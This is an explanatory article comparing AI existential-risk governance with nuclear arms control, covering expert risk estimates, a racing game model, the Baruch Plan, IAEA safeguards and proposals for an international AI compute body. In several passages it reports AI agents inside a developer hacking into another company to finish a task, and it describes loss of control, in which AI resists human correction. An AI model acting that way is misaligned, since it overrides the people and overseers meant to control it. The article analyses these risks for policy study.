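# Can AI Existential Risk Be Solved the Way Climate Change and Nuclear Weapons Are Managed?

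## What would count as a solution

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI leads to human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. People who warn of it often compare it to nuclear war and climate change, which governments have spent decades trying to manage by treaty.

The best-known warning of this kind is a single sentence in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Its signatories asked that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" become "a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who lead the AI developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed,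 but the leaders of Meta did not. Other signatories included AI professors from Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

The signatories did not propose any specific action. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the statement's purpose, according to its preamble, was to "open up discussion". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, added in the press release that the problem would need global action and as much effort as the world had put into lowering the risk of nuclear war. A government reading this would learn how much effort he wanted from it, but not what to do. The lack of a proposal may have helped the statement attract signatures, since people who favor opposing remedies can all sign a sentence that contains none.

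Governments disagree about how far to cut nuclear arsenals and greenhouse gas emissions, and about who should go first. But hardly anyone disputes that a war fought with fewer warheads would destroy less, or that lower emissions would slow warming. Whether AI has an equivalent measure depends partly on which danger one has in mind.

### The dangers in question

Surveys of experts usually define existential risk more broadly than human extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reuses the wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which covers human extinction and any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This includes a future in which people survive but never again make important decisions.

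Loss of control is the route to existential catastrophe that worries safety researchers most. It means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. It can begin when a system takes dangerous or illegal steps towards a goal that people gave it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. People could still step in, so this was not loss of control in the full sense. David Krueger, who heads Evitable, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the same newspaper about a slower path, in which people gradually give up power by handing more decisions to AI, including decisions about whom to kill in war.

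In cases of misuse, by contrast, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, so success in alignment would do a great deal to prevent loss of control but little to stop a terrorist with a model that follows instructions. Loss of control depends on what the leading developers build, which suggests something like arms control, meaning agreed limits on the number, type, testing or use of weapons. Misuse depends on who gets hold of a capable system, so preventing it is closer to non-proliferation, the effort to keep a dangerous technology from spreading to states or groups that lack it.

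How likely any of this is remains in dispute. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the people alive die within a five-year period. The median expert said 2% if AI progress is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. These are not strictly estimates of existential risk, because a disaster on that scale could fall well short of extinction. Some people in the field are more alarmed. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

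Others think that putting a probability on extinction is misleading. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that such surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and divided they are. In mid-2024 they asked researchers who had published AI papers an open question: what one thing most worries you about AI? Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with about 11%, followed by careless or inappropriate use, misinformation and lost jobs. The result shows that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but they could still think it possible, since a person can put the chance at 5% and worry more about misinformation. The answers also predate two years of fast progress in AI.

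### Five tests

Warhead cuts and emission cuts each have several useful properties, but a proposal for AI might have only some of them. Five tests distinguish these properties.

1. Is there a known remedy, meaning an action that would remove the danger if everyone took it? If every state scrapped its warheads, nuclear war would be impossible for as long as nobody built new ones.
2. Is there a measurable quantity to limit? Inspectors can count warheads, and governments can report emissions in tonnes. A promise to develop AI responsibly has no unit.
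3. Does each party gain if all comply? A state that prefers open competition to general restraint will stay out, or will sign and not mean it.
4. Can the parties detect cheating in time to respond? How much time they have depends on how quickly a cheat could turn a secret lead into something irreversible.
5. Does partial or late success help? Each tonne of carbon dioxide that stays out of the air lessens warming a little, even while other countries go on emitting.

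AI has trouble with the first of these. One candidate remedy is not to build systems above some level of capability. Every developer could do that tomorrow, though we would lose whatever good the systems would have done, and somebody has to say what the level is. The other is to solve alignment, which is a research result people hope for, not an action they can agree to take. The Los Angeles Times reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build systems that they cannot fully control or comprehend.

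The tests also depend on one another. Where partial success helps, the parties can tolerate slow detection of cheating because their losses from it are limited. But if a single developer outside an agreement could build a system that nobody can stop, restraint by everyone else would only delay the danger, and detection would have to be very fast.

### A two-state example

Parties can gain from an agreement and still break it. A small example from game theory, with illustrative numbers, shows why.

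Two states must each choose between racing ahead with the most capable AI and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 8. If only one races, it gets 10 because of the advantage it gains, and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. Racing also creates a chance of catastrophe, which lowers each state's payoff by 100 no matter who caused it. That chance is p when one state races and q when both do.

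| Outcome for a state | Payoff | If p = 1%, q = 2% | If p = 5%, q = 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| It races alone | 10 − 100p | 9 | 5 |
| It holds back, the other races | 2 − 100p | 1 | −3 |
| Both race | 5 − 100q | 3 | −2 |

If the other side holds back, a state gets 8 by holding back too and 10 − 100p by racing, so racing is better only if p is below 2%. If the other side races, the state gets 2 − 100p by holding back and 5 − 100q by racing, so racing is better as long as q exceeds p by less than 3 percentage points. In this second case, the other side has already created most of the danger, and a state that holds back faces that danger and loses the race as well.

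When the gap between q and p is below 3 points, the type of game depends on p. If p is below 2%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, and in the third column of the table both end up with 3 when they could have had 8. If p is above 2%, the same payoffs make an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and racing if the other races. Mutual restraint can then last without enforcement, because neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual racing can also last, because a state that stops on its own does worse, going from −2 to −3 in the last column.

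In an assurance game, whether a state holds back depends on how much it trusts the other to do the same, and it needs less trust when the danger looks greater. At p = 5% and q = 7%, holding back is the better bet if a state thinks the other is more than 25% likely to hold back too. At p = 3% and q = 5%, that threshold rises to 50%.

The two governments may also judge the danger differently, and one unconvinced government is enough to bring down the agreement. If the first believes the figures in the last column and the second believes those in the column before it, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first, expecting this, will race too.

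Both sides do better under mutual restraint than under mutual racing in every version of the example, so passing the test of mutual gain shows little by itself. Detection can do more, because the parties can penalize racing only if they notice it. At p = 1%, a side that races while the other holds back gets only 1 more than it would under mutual restraint. A penalty worth more than 1, if it is certain and arrives in time, removes the temptation to race and turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

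These results depend heavily on the invented figure of 100 for the loss from a catastrophe. If leaders put the loss at 1,000, the threshold for p drops from 2% to 0.2%, and the largest gap between q and p that still favours racing shrinks to 0.3 percentage points. A leader who sees extinction as an almost unlimited loss will therefore hold back whatever the other side does, provided that a second racer adds at least a little to the danger. The same game is a prisoner's dilemma to a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary.

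Real estimates vary enough to fall on both sides of a threshold like this. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates of the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1%, 10% and 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". The researchers were estimating the overall danger, not p, so their answers shouldn't be used directly in the table. But governments that take advice from such a field could easily disagree about which game they are playing.

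### The nuclear comparison and its critics

Rivals have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons, and much of the writing on AI governance draws on that history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 such works. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to military AI.

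Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology. Scholars in this area study the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first failed attempts at international control. One question is whether secrecy helped. The physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to keep fission research quiet had limited or ambiguous success, and Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Toby Ord infers that a leading AI project could not count on secrecy to keep its rivals far behind, and so should not leave its safety work until the last moment.

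The second area is international security. Scholars in this field tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but they still find arms race theory useful. In one model, spending on safety can raise the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. In an argument that closely fits the two-state example, Boudreaux and colleagues say a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean and what they would gain from collective restraint.

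The third area covers international institutions and agreements. Many works in it take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, as a model, and most of those also list reasons why it would not transfer to AI. A recurring worry is verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, writing on arms control for military AI, ask whether a limit is desirable to both sides and technically feasible, including whether it can be verified. These questions are close to three of the five tests above. The fourth area is domestic safety regulation, where scholars borrow from the rules for nuclear power plants. One proposal would require developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, while others concern liability and accident reporting. Hatz calls this group quite optimistic.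 A state can adopt such rules without waiting for its rivals to agree.

Hatz's central finding is that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely similar. Nuclear history provides warnings about what fails and concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a strategic situation precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since serious people once considered handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. However, Hatz selected works because they drew lessons from the nuclear case, so writers who think it offers no lessons had little chance of being included.

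Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, that comparing AI with nuclear weapons and climate change distorts the debate on regulation. They say nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable risk from early on, whereas in June 2023 there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. They add that a bomb requires special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that inspectors can measure, while AI is essentially software, which is hard to contain and can be used for almost anything. They would rather borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases and audits, and from the UN's climate science panel.

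The objection about evidence is weaker than it was in 2023, but it still partly holds. Agents that break into another company's systems are a kind of evidence that was scarce then, but nobody can infer from them that AI could end humanity. The physical objection concerns two of the five tests, the measurable quantity and timely detection, and even fellow critics accept it only in part. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also hold that the differences outweigh the similarities, yet they point out that training an advanced model takes specialised chips, just as a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium. By their account, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. They worry more about what happens after training, because no clear line separates a civilian model from a dangerous one, and little can stop a model from spreading once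 its developer has released it openly. They would therefore limit what states do with AI instead of trying to contain the technology, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships should behave near one another at sea without limiting the ships themselves.

A third complaint is that the comparison with nuclear war misrepresents the danger. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack call it "misleadingly simple" in a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) carries their opening argument as *Today's AI Threat*. They fear a return of the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous, and suggest a comparison with nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of climatic and social breakdowns that could follow a nuclear war. If they are right, the test of partial success looks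 much easier to pass, because a modest measure can do some good at many points in a cascade of disruptions but at only one point in a single irreversible event.

This disagreement is partly about the analogy's purpose. The critics mostly attack the idea of copying nuclear institutions, which Hatz does not defend. For her, learning that a nuclear method will not work for AI is also a lesson. Hatz and the critics still disagree about whether talk of nuclear war misleads governments, and a review of scholarly works cannot settle that.

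Klyman and Piliero also point out that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI has not yet caused mass deaths. This difference bears directly on the two-state example, because in 1945 every government learned at the same moment what the new weapon could do, and no event has yet given governments a comparable common view of AI. But that shared knowledge was not enough to save the Baruch Plan, the first formal proposal to place atomic energy under international control, which came less than a year after the bombings and failed.

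## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if an international body took control of atomic energy everywhere. Historians doubt that the offer was wholly sincere. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI, still counts it as a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

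### What Hiroshima changed

Until August 1945 the bomb was secret, and only a few people could discuss how to govern it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". After the bombings, proposals for international control spread quickly, and by December 1945 the US State Department had an official plan.

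Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this openness partly to the bomb and partly to the timing. The war had made ordinary politics look like a failure, and governments were already founding new bodies such as the United Nations. The scientists who had built the bomb also used their new fame to campaign for controls on it.

But people drew very different conclusions from the same event. The US Army expected atomic bombs to help slow a Soviet advance without transforming war, while Churchill hoped they would keep the Soviet Union in check. Stalin sped up his bomb project. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans surveyed opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, although 90% thought the secret would not last and others would soon build their own.

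Governments could not tell from Hiroshima how likely an arms race was to end in nuclear war. In the two-state example, whether holding back is worthwhile depends on that probability. After an AI disaster, governments could similarly agree that something terrible had happened but disagree about how likely it was to happen again.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, drafted most of its report and finished in March.

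The consultants rejected a system in which states promise not to build bombs and inspectors check. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) quotes their unanimous view that there was "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection. Atomic energy has both peaceful and military uses, so inspectors would have had to judge what each plant was for, and the consultants expected endless disputes over those judgements.

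Under the proposal, a UN body called the Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant with a military use. States could still do peaceful research and operate power reactors under the authority's licence, using fuel it supplied. This would have made cheating much easier to recognise, because any uranium mine or refinery under national control would have broken the rules, whatever its purpose.

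The consultants also proposed that the authority spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if it collapsed, no country would hold a large advantage over the others. The plan would then still be a modest success, because a state would at least not regret having joined.

The weakest part of the plan was Oppenheimer's technical suggestion that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, which would make it useless for bombs but still good for power. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, attacked the idea soon after publication, and it turned out not to work. This left the plan without the clear technical line it needed between safe and dangerous uses. The consultants also left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and whether it would destroy its existing ones or pass them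 to the UN.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to act as a "messenger boy" for the report and rewrote parts of it. He opened his speech on 14 June by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

Baruch's best-known change concerned punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied more on transparency and cooperation between the two powers than on immediate penalties. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters so that no great power could block the punishment. Acheson and others thought the veto was a distraction, since other states could go to war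 with a treaty violator whether or not the Security Council approved.

The order of the steps mattered more. The report had already left the handover of American bombs until the end, and Baruch added a survey of Soviet resources at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn after giving up very little. Baruch also returned mining and refining to private industry, under the authority's inspection. This weakened the report's most original feature, because inspectors would again have had to watch sites that others ran.

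Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Because only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed before it had much assurance about the Soviet programme.

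Each government was asking the other to give up its main advantage first. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were that the United States did not know the state of Soviet atomic research or the size of Soviet uranium and thorium supplies. Baruch wanted the Soviets to disclose both before Washington decided whether to continue negotiating.

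In December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat the plan because no scheme could work without Soviet participation. By then both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

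### Why it failed

Stalin would probably have refused any version of the plan. After August 1945 he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb, and he does not seem to have feared the weapon or an arms race very much. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) also stresses that the Soviet Union would not accept strict monitoring and sanctions.

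The Soviet Union's fear of inspection had some basis. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have found the sites American bombers needed to hit, and several US generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before the Soviet Union got the bomb. The Soviet physicist D.V. Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice.

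Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, put more weight on the offer itself. As Hatz reports, they conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance, and they warn that an AI agreement which locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. The details of the plan support their view, because even if the United States had kept every promise, its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists would not. But a fairer plan was hard to design, since any order of steps favours one side when only one side has the weapon.

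Washington was also in no hurry, largely because of Groves. From November 1945 he usually said that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so people who did not know about the effort could not check his reasoning. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from pressing the point. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than four years after Groves began giving his estimate.

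Secrecy also misled US military planners. In January 1946 they drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Secrecy did not keep Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project either, which is why Toby Ord doubts that secrecy would keep an AI project's rivals far behind.

Domestic politics made the American offer worse. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch chose advisers who knew little about atomic matters. News in February 1946 of Soviet spying had already weakened public support for cooperation. Many of the scientists who might have defended the original report were busy fighting over whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy in the United States.

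Secrecy and domestic politics help explain why the American offer was poor and why Washington gave up on it so quickly, but they do not show that a better offer would have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would not have, and call the failure "overdetermined". They think international control would have required very different circumstances, such as rough military parity between the two powers or a more accommodating Soviet leadership. They also acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side, and nobody ever offered Stalin a more generous plan.

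The 1946 negotiators had a plausible remedy and physical materials to control, and AI negotiators cannot be sure of having either. But the 1946 negotiators had no deal that both sides saw as a gain. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a weaker one because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades, and Stalin preferred having a bomb to having a deal.

### The lock-in argument

Another argument, which builds on the work of the late Nathan Sears, is that by the time most people recognise that a technology threatens everyone, institutions have grown up around it and made it hard to remove. When the technology is new, people disagree about the danger. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb threatened everyone, and Stalin seems never to have considered the possibility. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss the general problem as the Collingridge dilemma. Early rules may not fit risks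 that nobody understands yet, while late rules have to bind people who already have the technology and are less willing to accept them.

Nuclear weapons then proved hard to give up because many people believe they prevent major wars, even though a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. The chance of failure may be small in any one year, but it adds up. At an illustrative 1% a year, it is about 8% over a leader's eight years in office and about 63% over a century. Each generation gets the benefit and leaves most of the expected harm to later generations.

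AI could follow the same pattern if each more capable model brings large profits and only a little extra risk. Alignment may need constant work as systems change, in which case the risk would persist much as the nuclear risk has. Many people expect AI to be different because they see superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, as a one-time danger that would end if somebody solved alignment.

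Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is already a major economic technology used around the world, whereas the economic value of atomic energy was still unclear in 1946. If governments wait for agreement about the danger, they will therefore have to give up more to restrain AI. Early uncertainty can make restraint easier, because governments that do not know who will win a race have less to give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits might be easiest to introduce before any country pulls too far ahead.

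### An international monopoly on advanced AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues want governments to reconsider the Acheson-Lilienthal idea for AI. In their version, one international body would hold the resources needed to develop the most advanced systems, under rules agreed between states, and all nations would share the benefits. The controlled material would be advanced chips instead of uranium. The body might control their supply and track where they go, while other people could still write code and analyse data.

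The main attraction is that it would require less intrusive monitoring. If states and companies keep large numbers of chips but promise not to train models above some limit, somebody has to check what they are running. If only the international body has enough chips, a large cluster anywhere else is evidence of cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a big enough lead could discourage others from competing at all, and suggest that the United States and the EU might pool their resources to get one. China, however, could see such a lead much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's plan.

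They also hope that an agency without military forces could not easily dominate its members, just as an international scientific agency would have no means of delivering a warhead. The comparison is weaker for AI because a bomb needs an aircraft or missile to deliver it, while AI agents have already broken into another company's systems from inside a developer's network.

The objections are serious, and Emery-Xu and colleagues raise most of them themselves. Governments would hand part of their security to a body they do not fully control. That body could abuse its power, or a group of states could capture it and exclude everyone else, and countries in the Global South would have good reason to distrust it. One possible safeguard is to make large training runs technically impossible unless several major powers supply a digital key. Another is to put the data centres where any major power could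 destroy them. Both would reassure the major powers more than small states, which might have neither a key nor the means to attack.

ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes from the Baruch Plan the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit, but it describes the loss as largely symbolic. For the Soviet Union in 1946, the loss would have been substantial, because it would have had to admit foreign inspectors and forgo atomic bombs while the United States still had some. An AI monopoly would also require real sacrifices, including control over a technology on which armies and economies increasingly depend.

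Chips may also be harder to control than ore, because better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of computing can do. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a computer vision model halves every six months. At that rate, a task that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 16 in three years. The international body could stay ahead by using ever more chips, but it could not stop others from eventually building systems once thought too dangerous to allow.

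Emery-Xu and colleagues think a non-proliferation regime is the most feasible international option, and they do not claim that a monopoly is the most likely outcome. Such a regime would leave the technology with a few leading powers, though it might not stop them from racing one another. Two years earlier, Trager had similarly written that arms control generally "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

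Ownership of the technology has also changed. In the 1940s states funded and controlled atomic development, so Truman could offer to hand over American plants without the consent of private owners. Companies now build most advanced AI, and a government that joined a monopoly would have to buy, seize or close part of a private industry. Governments might accept monitoring of private companies more readily, since they guard their own military projects more closely. But Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that governments will leave the field to companies for long.

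Advocates of AI control also have no event like Hiroshima to cite. They have to persuade governments with experiments, forecasts and smaller incidents. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the accident risks of AI are harder to grasp than the danger of a bomb. If governments wait for a disaster to convince them, the technology may by then be too entrenched to remove.

The last difference is the size of the lead. American officials in 1946 expected to stay ahead for many years, while the leading AI developers now release comparable models within months of one another. This could make a bargain easier, because rivals with similar capabilities can make similar concessions at the same time. A small lead also leaves less time to detect cheating. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a single violation might give the violator enough power to make retaliation impossible. A monopoly would therefore have to absorb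 all the leading projects almost at once, because a country that held out for a few months could end up with the most capable system.

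## Nuclear treaties and their inspectors

The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that promises and inspections could not keep the world safe from atomic bombs. After the Baruch Plan failed, governments built a system of both anyway. One treaty aims to keep most states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Another series of treaties limited the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals until the last treaty expired in February 2026.

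### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 convinced many leaders that they needed agreements on nuclear weapons. The most important result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their weapons. All other members promised never to make any, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civil nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no date for it.

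The bargain is unequal, but a state without the bomb can still gain from it. A state that fears a neighbour's bomb more than it wants its own has good reason not to build one, as long as it can see that the neighbour isn't building one either. This is the assurance game from the two-state example, and inspections provide the assurance. Some governments worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the nuclear powers eased this worry by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection.

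### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

IAEA inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting enough of either in the right form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are fairly rare and give off radiation, so they are unusually easy to track. Inspection is still difficult because civil nuclear power needs much of the same equipment as bomb-making. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can enrich it for a bomb after some rearrangement, and every reactor produces plutonium as a by-product.

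Each state declares its nuclear facilities and the material in them, and inspectors check these declarations on site. They count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the stored material. Inspectors also compare each building with its declared floor plan.

The agency bases its goals on how much material a state would need for one bomb, which it calls a "significant quantity", and how soon the state could turn that material into a weapon.

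| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

Critics find these goals too lax. Some say a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of the listed amounts, and that modern plants enrich uranium much faster than assumed in the schedule.

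Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they take random samples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a store holds 1,000 cans and a state wants to steal 8 kg of plutonium. If the state takes 80 g from each of 100 cans, inspectors who precisely measure 22 random cans have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the cans it took from. If it takes 800 g from each of 10 cans, they need to sample about 205 cans for the same chance, but a quick, rough measurement of each is enough to detect the loss. The agency therefore measures many containers roughly and a few precisely. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90–95% chance of detection. Verification cost about $150 million in total in 2022, which is very little by military standards.

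### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the treaty's standard safeguards. States that wanted a bomb usually built secret facilities instead. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia.

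Iraq ran its secret nuclear programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. Other governments discovered how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after a US-led coalition defeated the country in 1991. The diplomats who negotiated the standard safeguards had not designed them to find hidden sites. By various accounts, they expected intelligence agencies to do that, doubted that most states could produce bomb material on their own, and thought no government would let inspectors go wherever they liked.

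After this failure, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have adopted it, but many have not. Inspectors still rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

In North Korea, the agency's first inspections showed that the government had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Years of diplomacy followed, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iran, inspectors using the protocol found particles of processed uranium at three undeclared sites, and Iran struggled to explain them. Iran also openly enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants, and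 Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

Inspectors gave years of warning in both countries. But the treaty sets no penalties, so the agency can only report a violation to the UN and leave governments to decide what to do. An AI agreement that relied on inspection would have to solve the same problem, and governments might need to respond much faster.

Nuclear weapons have spread far less than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today: the original five; India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty; and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them before it joined. The treaty doesn't account for the whole difference, because Kennedy was warning about a possibility and many states had other reasons not to build weapons, such as the cost of a programme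 or the protection of a nuclear-armed ally.

Members now struggle to agree on anything further. Their 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without a final document, the third failure in a row. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already cut the draft's reference to Iranian "non-compliance", its concerns about North Korea, and a direct call for new US-Russian arms talks. The treaty remains in force, but in November Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found members divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the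 original bargain.

### Counting missiles and warheads

The United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear arsenals, which the IAEA has never policed. What the two countries agreed to limit depended on what they could see. The Soviet Union feared espionage and refused to admit inspectors, so the SALT I agreements of 1972 capped missiles and missile defences, which satellites could monitor.

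The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, so a single missile of that kind would have proved a violation. Each side told the other where its missiles were and when it destroyed them, and inspectors checked. START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. Under these two treaties, teams of 30 monitors lived beside a total of three missile assembly plants and checked everything leaving them that was large enough to hold a banned missile.

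Exchanging detailed data made lying harder. If a country declared only a national total, the other side would have to know about most of its bases to prove the figure false. With a figure for every base, visiting one base could be enough. Satellites monitored places that inspectors could not enter, and the parties agreed not to interfere with this monitoring, for instance by hiding mobile missiles under nets.

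New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning how they were built, so the host opened the front of the missile and put a soft cover over its contents. The limits did not apply to warheads in storage, so a country could comply and still own thousands more.

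Baker found only one allegation of a serious secret violation under the three treaties with extensive inspections. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing a missile that the treaty banned, and it later withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively concluded that American monitoring was adequate, although the date of the accusation doesn't show when American intelligence first noticed the suspected violation.

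### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and Russia stopped the required data exchanges, though both Russia and the United States said they would keep to the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the expiry left the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century.

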